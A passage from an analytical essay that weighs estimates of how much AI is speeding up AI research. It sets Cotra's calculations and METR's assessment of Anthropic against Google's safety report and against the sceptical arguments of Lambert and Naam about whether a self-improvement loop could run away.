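Her estimate has three steps. First, growth in training runs supplies part of the progress and has not sped up, so algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share. Second, researchers also need compute for experiments, so if labour and compute matter equally and compute grows as before, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. Third, months of faster progress have used up easy improvements, which raises her estimate to about 10.

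Cotra says Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12. She finds the agreement surprisingly good, but the 12 is another self-report. Her calculation also assumes a σ of one between labour and experimental compute. With a lower σ, doubling progress would require speeding up researchers even more.

Cotra argues that the speed-up could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her figures alone do not put the loop above the threshold. Reported gains tripled, from 4 to 12, in about seven months. At the industry's usual pace, the index rises by about 8 points in that time, so each point added 14 per cent to people's output. If the index rose twice as fast, each point added only 7 per cent. Cotra gives labour half the weight in research, so each point added 7 or 3.5 per cent to research effort, below the 15 per cent that the calibration requires.

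Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also expects further acceleration. He reads METR's report as finding no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent it. If so, the gain per point may keep rising. But a shortage of experiments or data might appear only after AI labour has grown much more. The redactions also make it impossible to know how closely METR could look for early signs of such a shortage.

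### Google's different result

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. Both findings can be true, because if ideas are getting harder to find, AI may have to help more and more just to keep progress at the same rate.

Google was also keeping up. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and closer to the lead than any Google model since February. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. If Anthropic had been improving twice as fast for a year, the gap would probably be larger. Google may have kept up by spending more on compute, or Anthropic may be keeping its best models for internal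 use. The 1.4-fold estimate, which covers all developers, may instead be closer to the truth for Anthropic too.

### The sceptics

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI will become central to its own development but expects friction to weaken the loop. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he says that a runaway loop requires models to keep producing better models, each improvement to be larger than the last, and the process to lose no efficiency. He expects more compute and more agents to bring more repetition and waste, making progress closer to linear than exponential.

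He argues in part that AI does best at improving one score at a time. The best researchers make many ideas work together, and a model with a better score isn't always more useful. He says more than 90 per cent of the difficulty in post-training is in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially in achieving it without making the model worse at other things.

Losses alone do not rule out acceleration, though. In the reproduction-number model, they reduce how much of the gain survives, so if half is lost, AI's possible contribution has to be 30 per cent per point instead of 15. METR's result also counts against a straight line. Steady exponential growth in effective compute already appears as a straight line on the index, and Anthropic's line has become steeper. But METR measured well-specified tasks, where Lambert expects AI to do well, so his doubts about broader research remain unanswered.

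The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) uses Cunningham and colleagues' model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and concludes that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is now to sustain itself, which puts its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2. The spending-share method gives the same range if companies spend 10 per cent of their research budgets on running AI researchers. Naam adds that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. Writing in September, he saw no signs of runaway acceleration.

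Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published the essay, calls himself agnostic because the case rests on many assumptions. He doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, since he expects even ordinary progress to make AI strongly superhuman in most respects.

METR's assessment, published six weeks after Naam's essay, allows a rough test of his estimate that the loop has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which would eventually make progress 11 to 25 per cent faster. METR's estimates imply that AI has already made Anthropic's progress about 70 per cent faster. The company's loop would then be at least twice as strong as Naam thinks, though still below the threshold if the speed-up has finished. When the comparison includes all developers' models, the same 80 per cent share gives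 a speed-up of about 30 per cent, only slightly above Naam's range.
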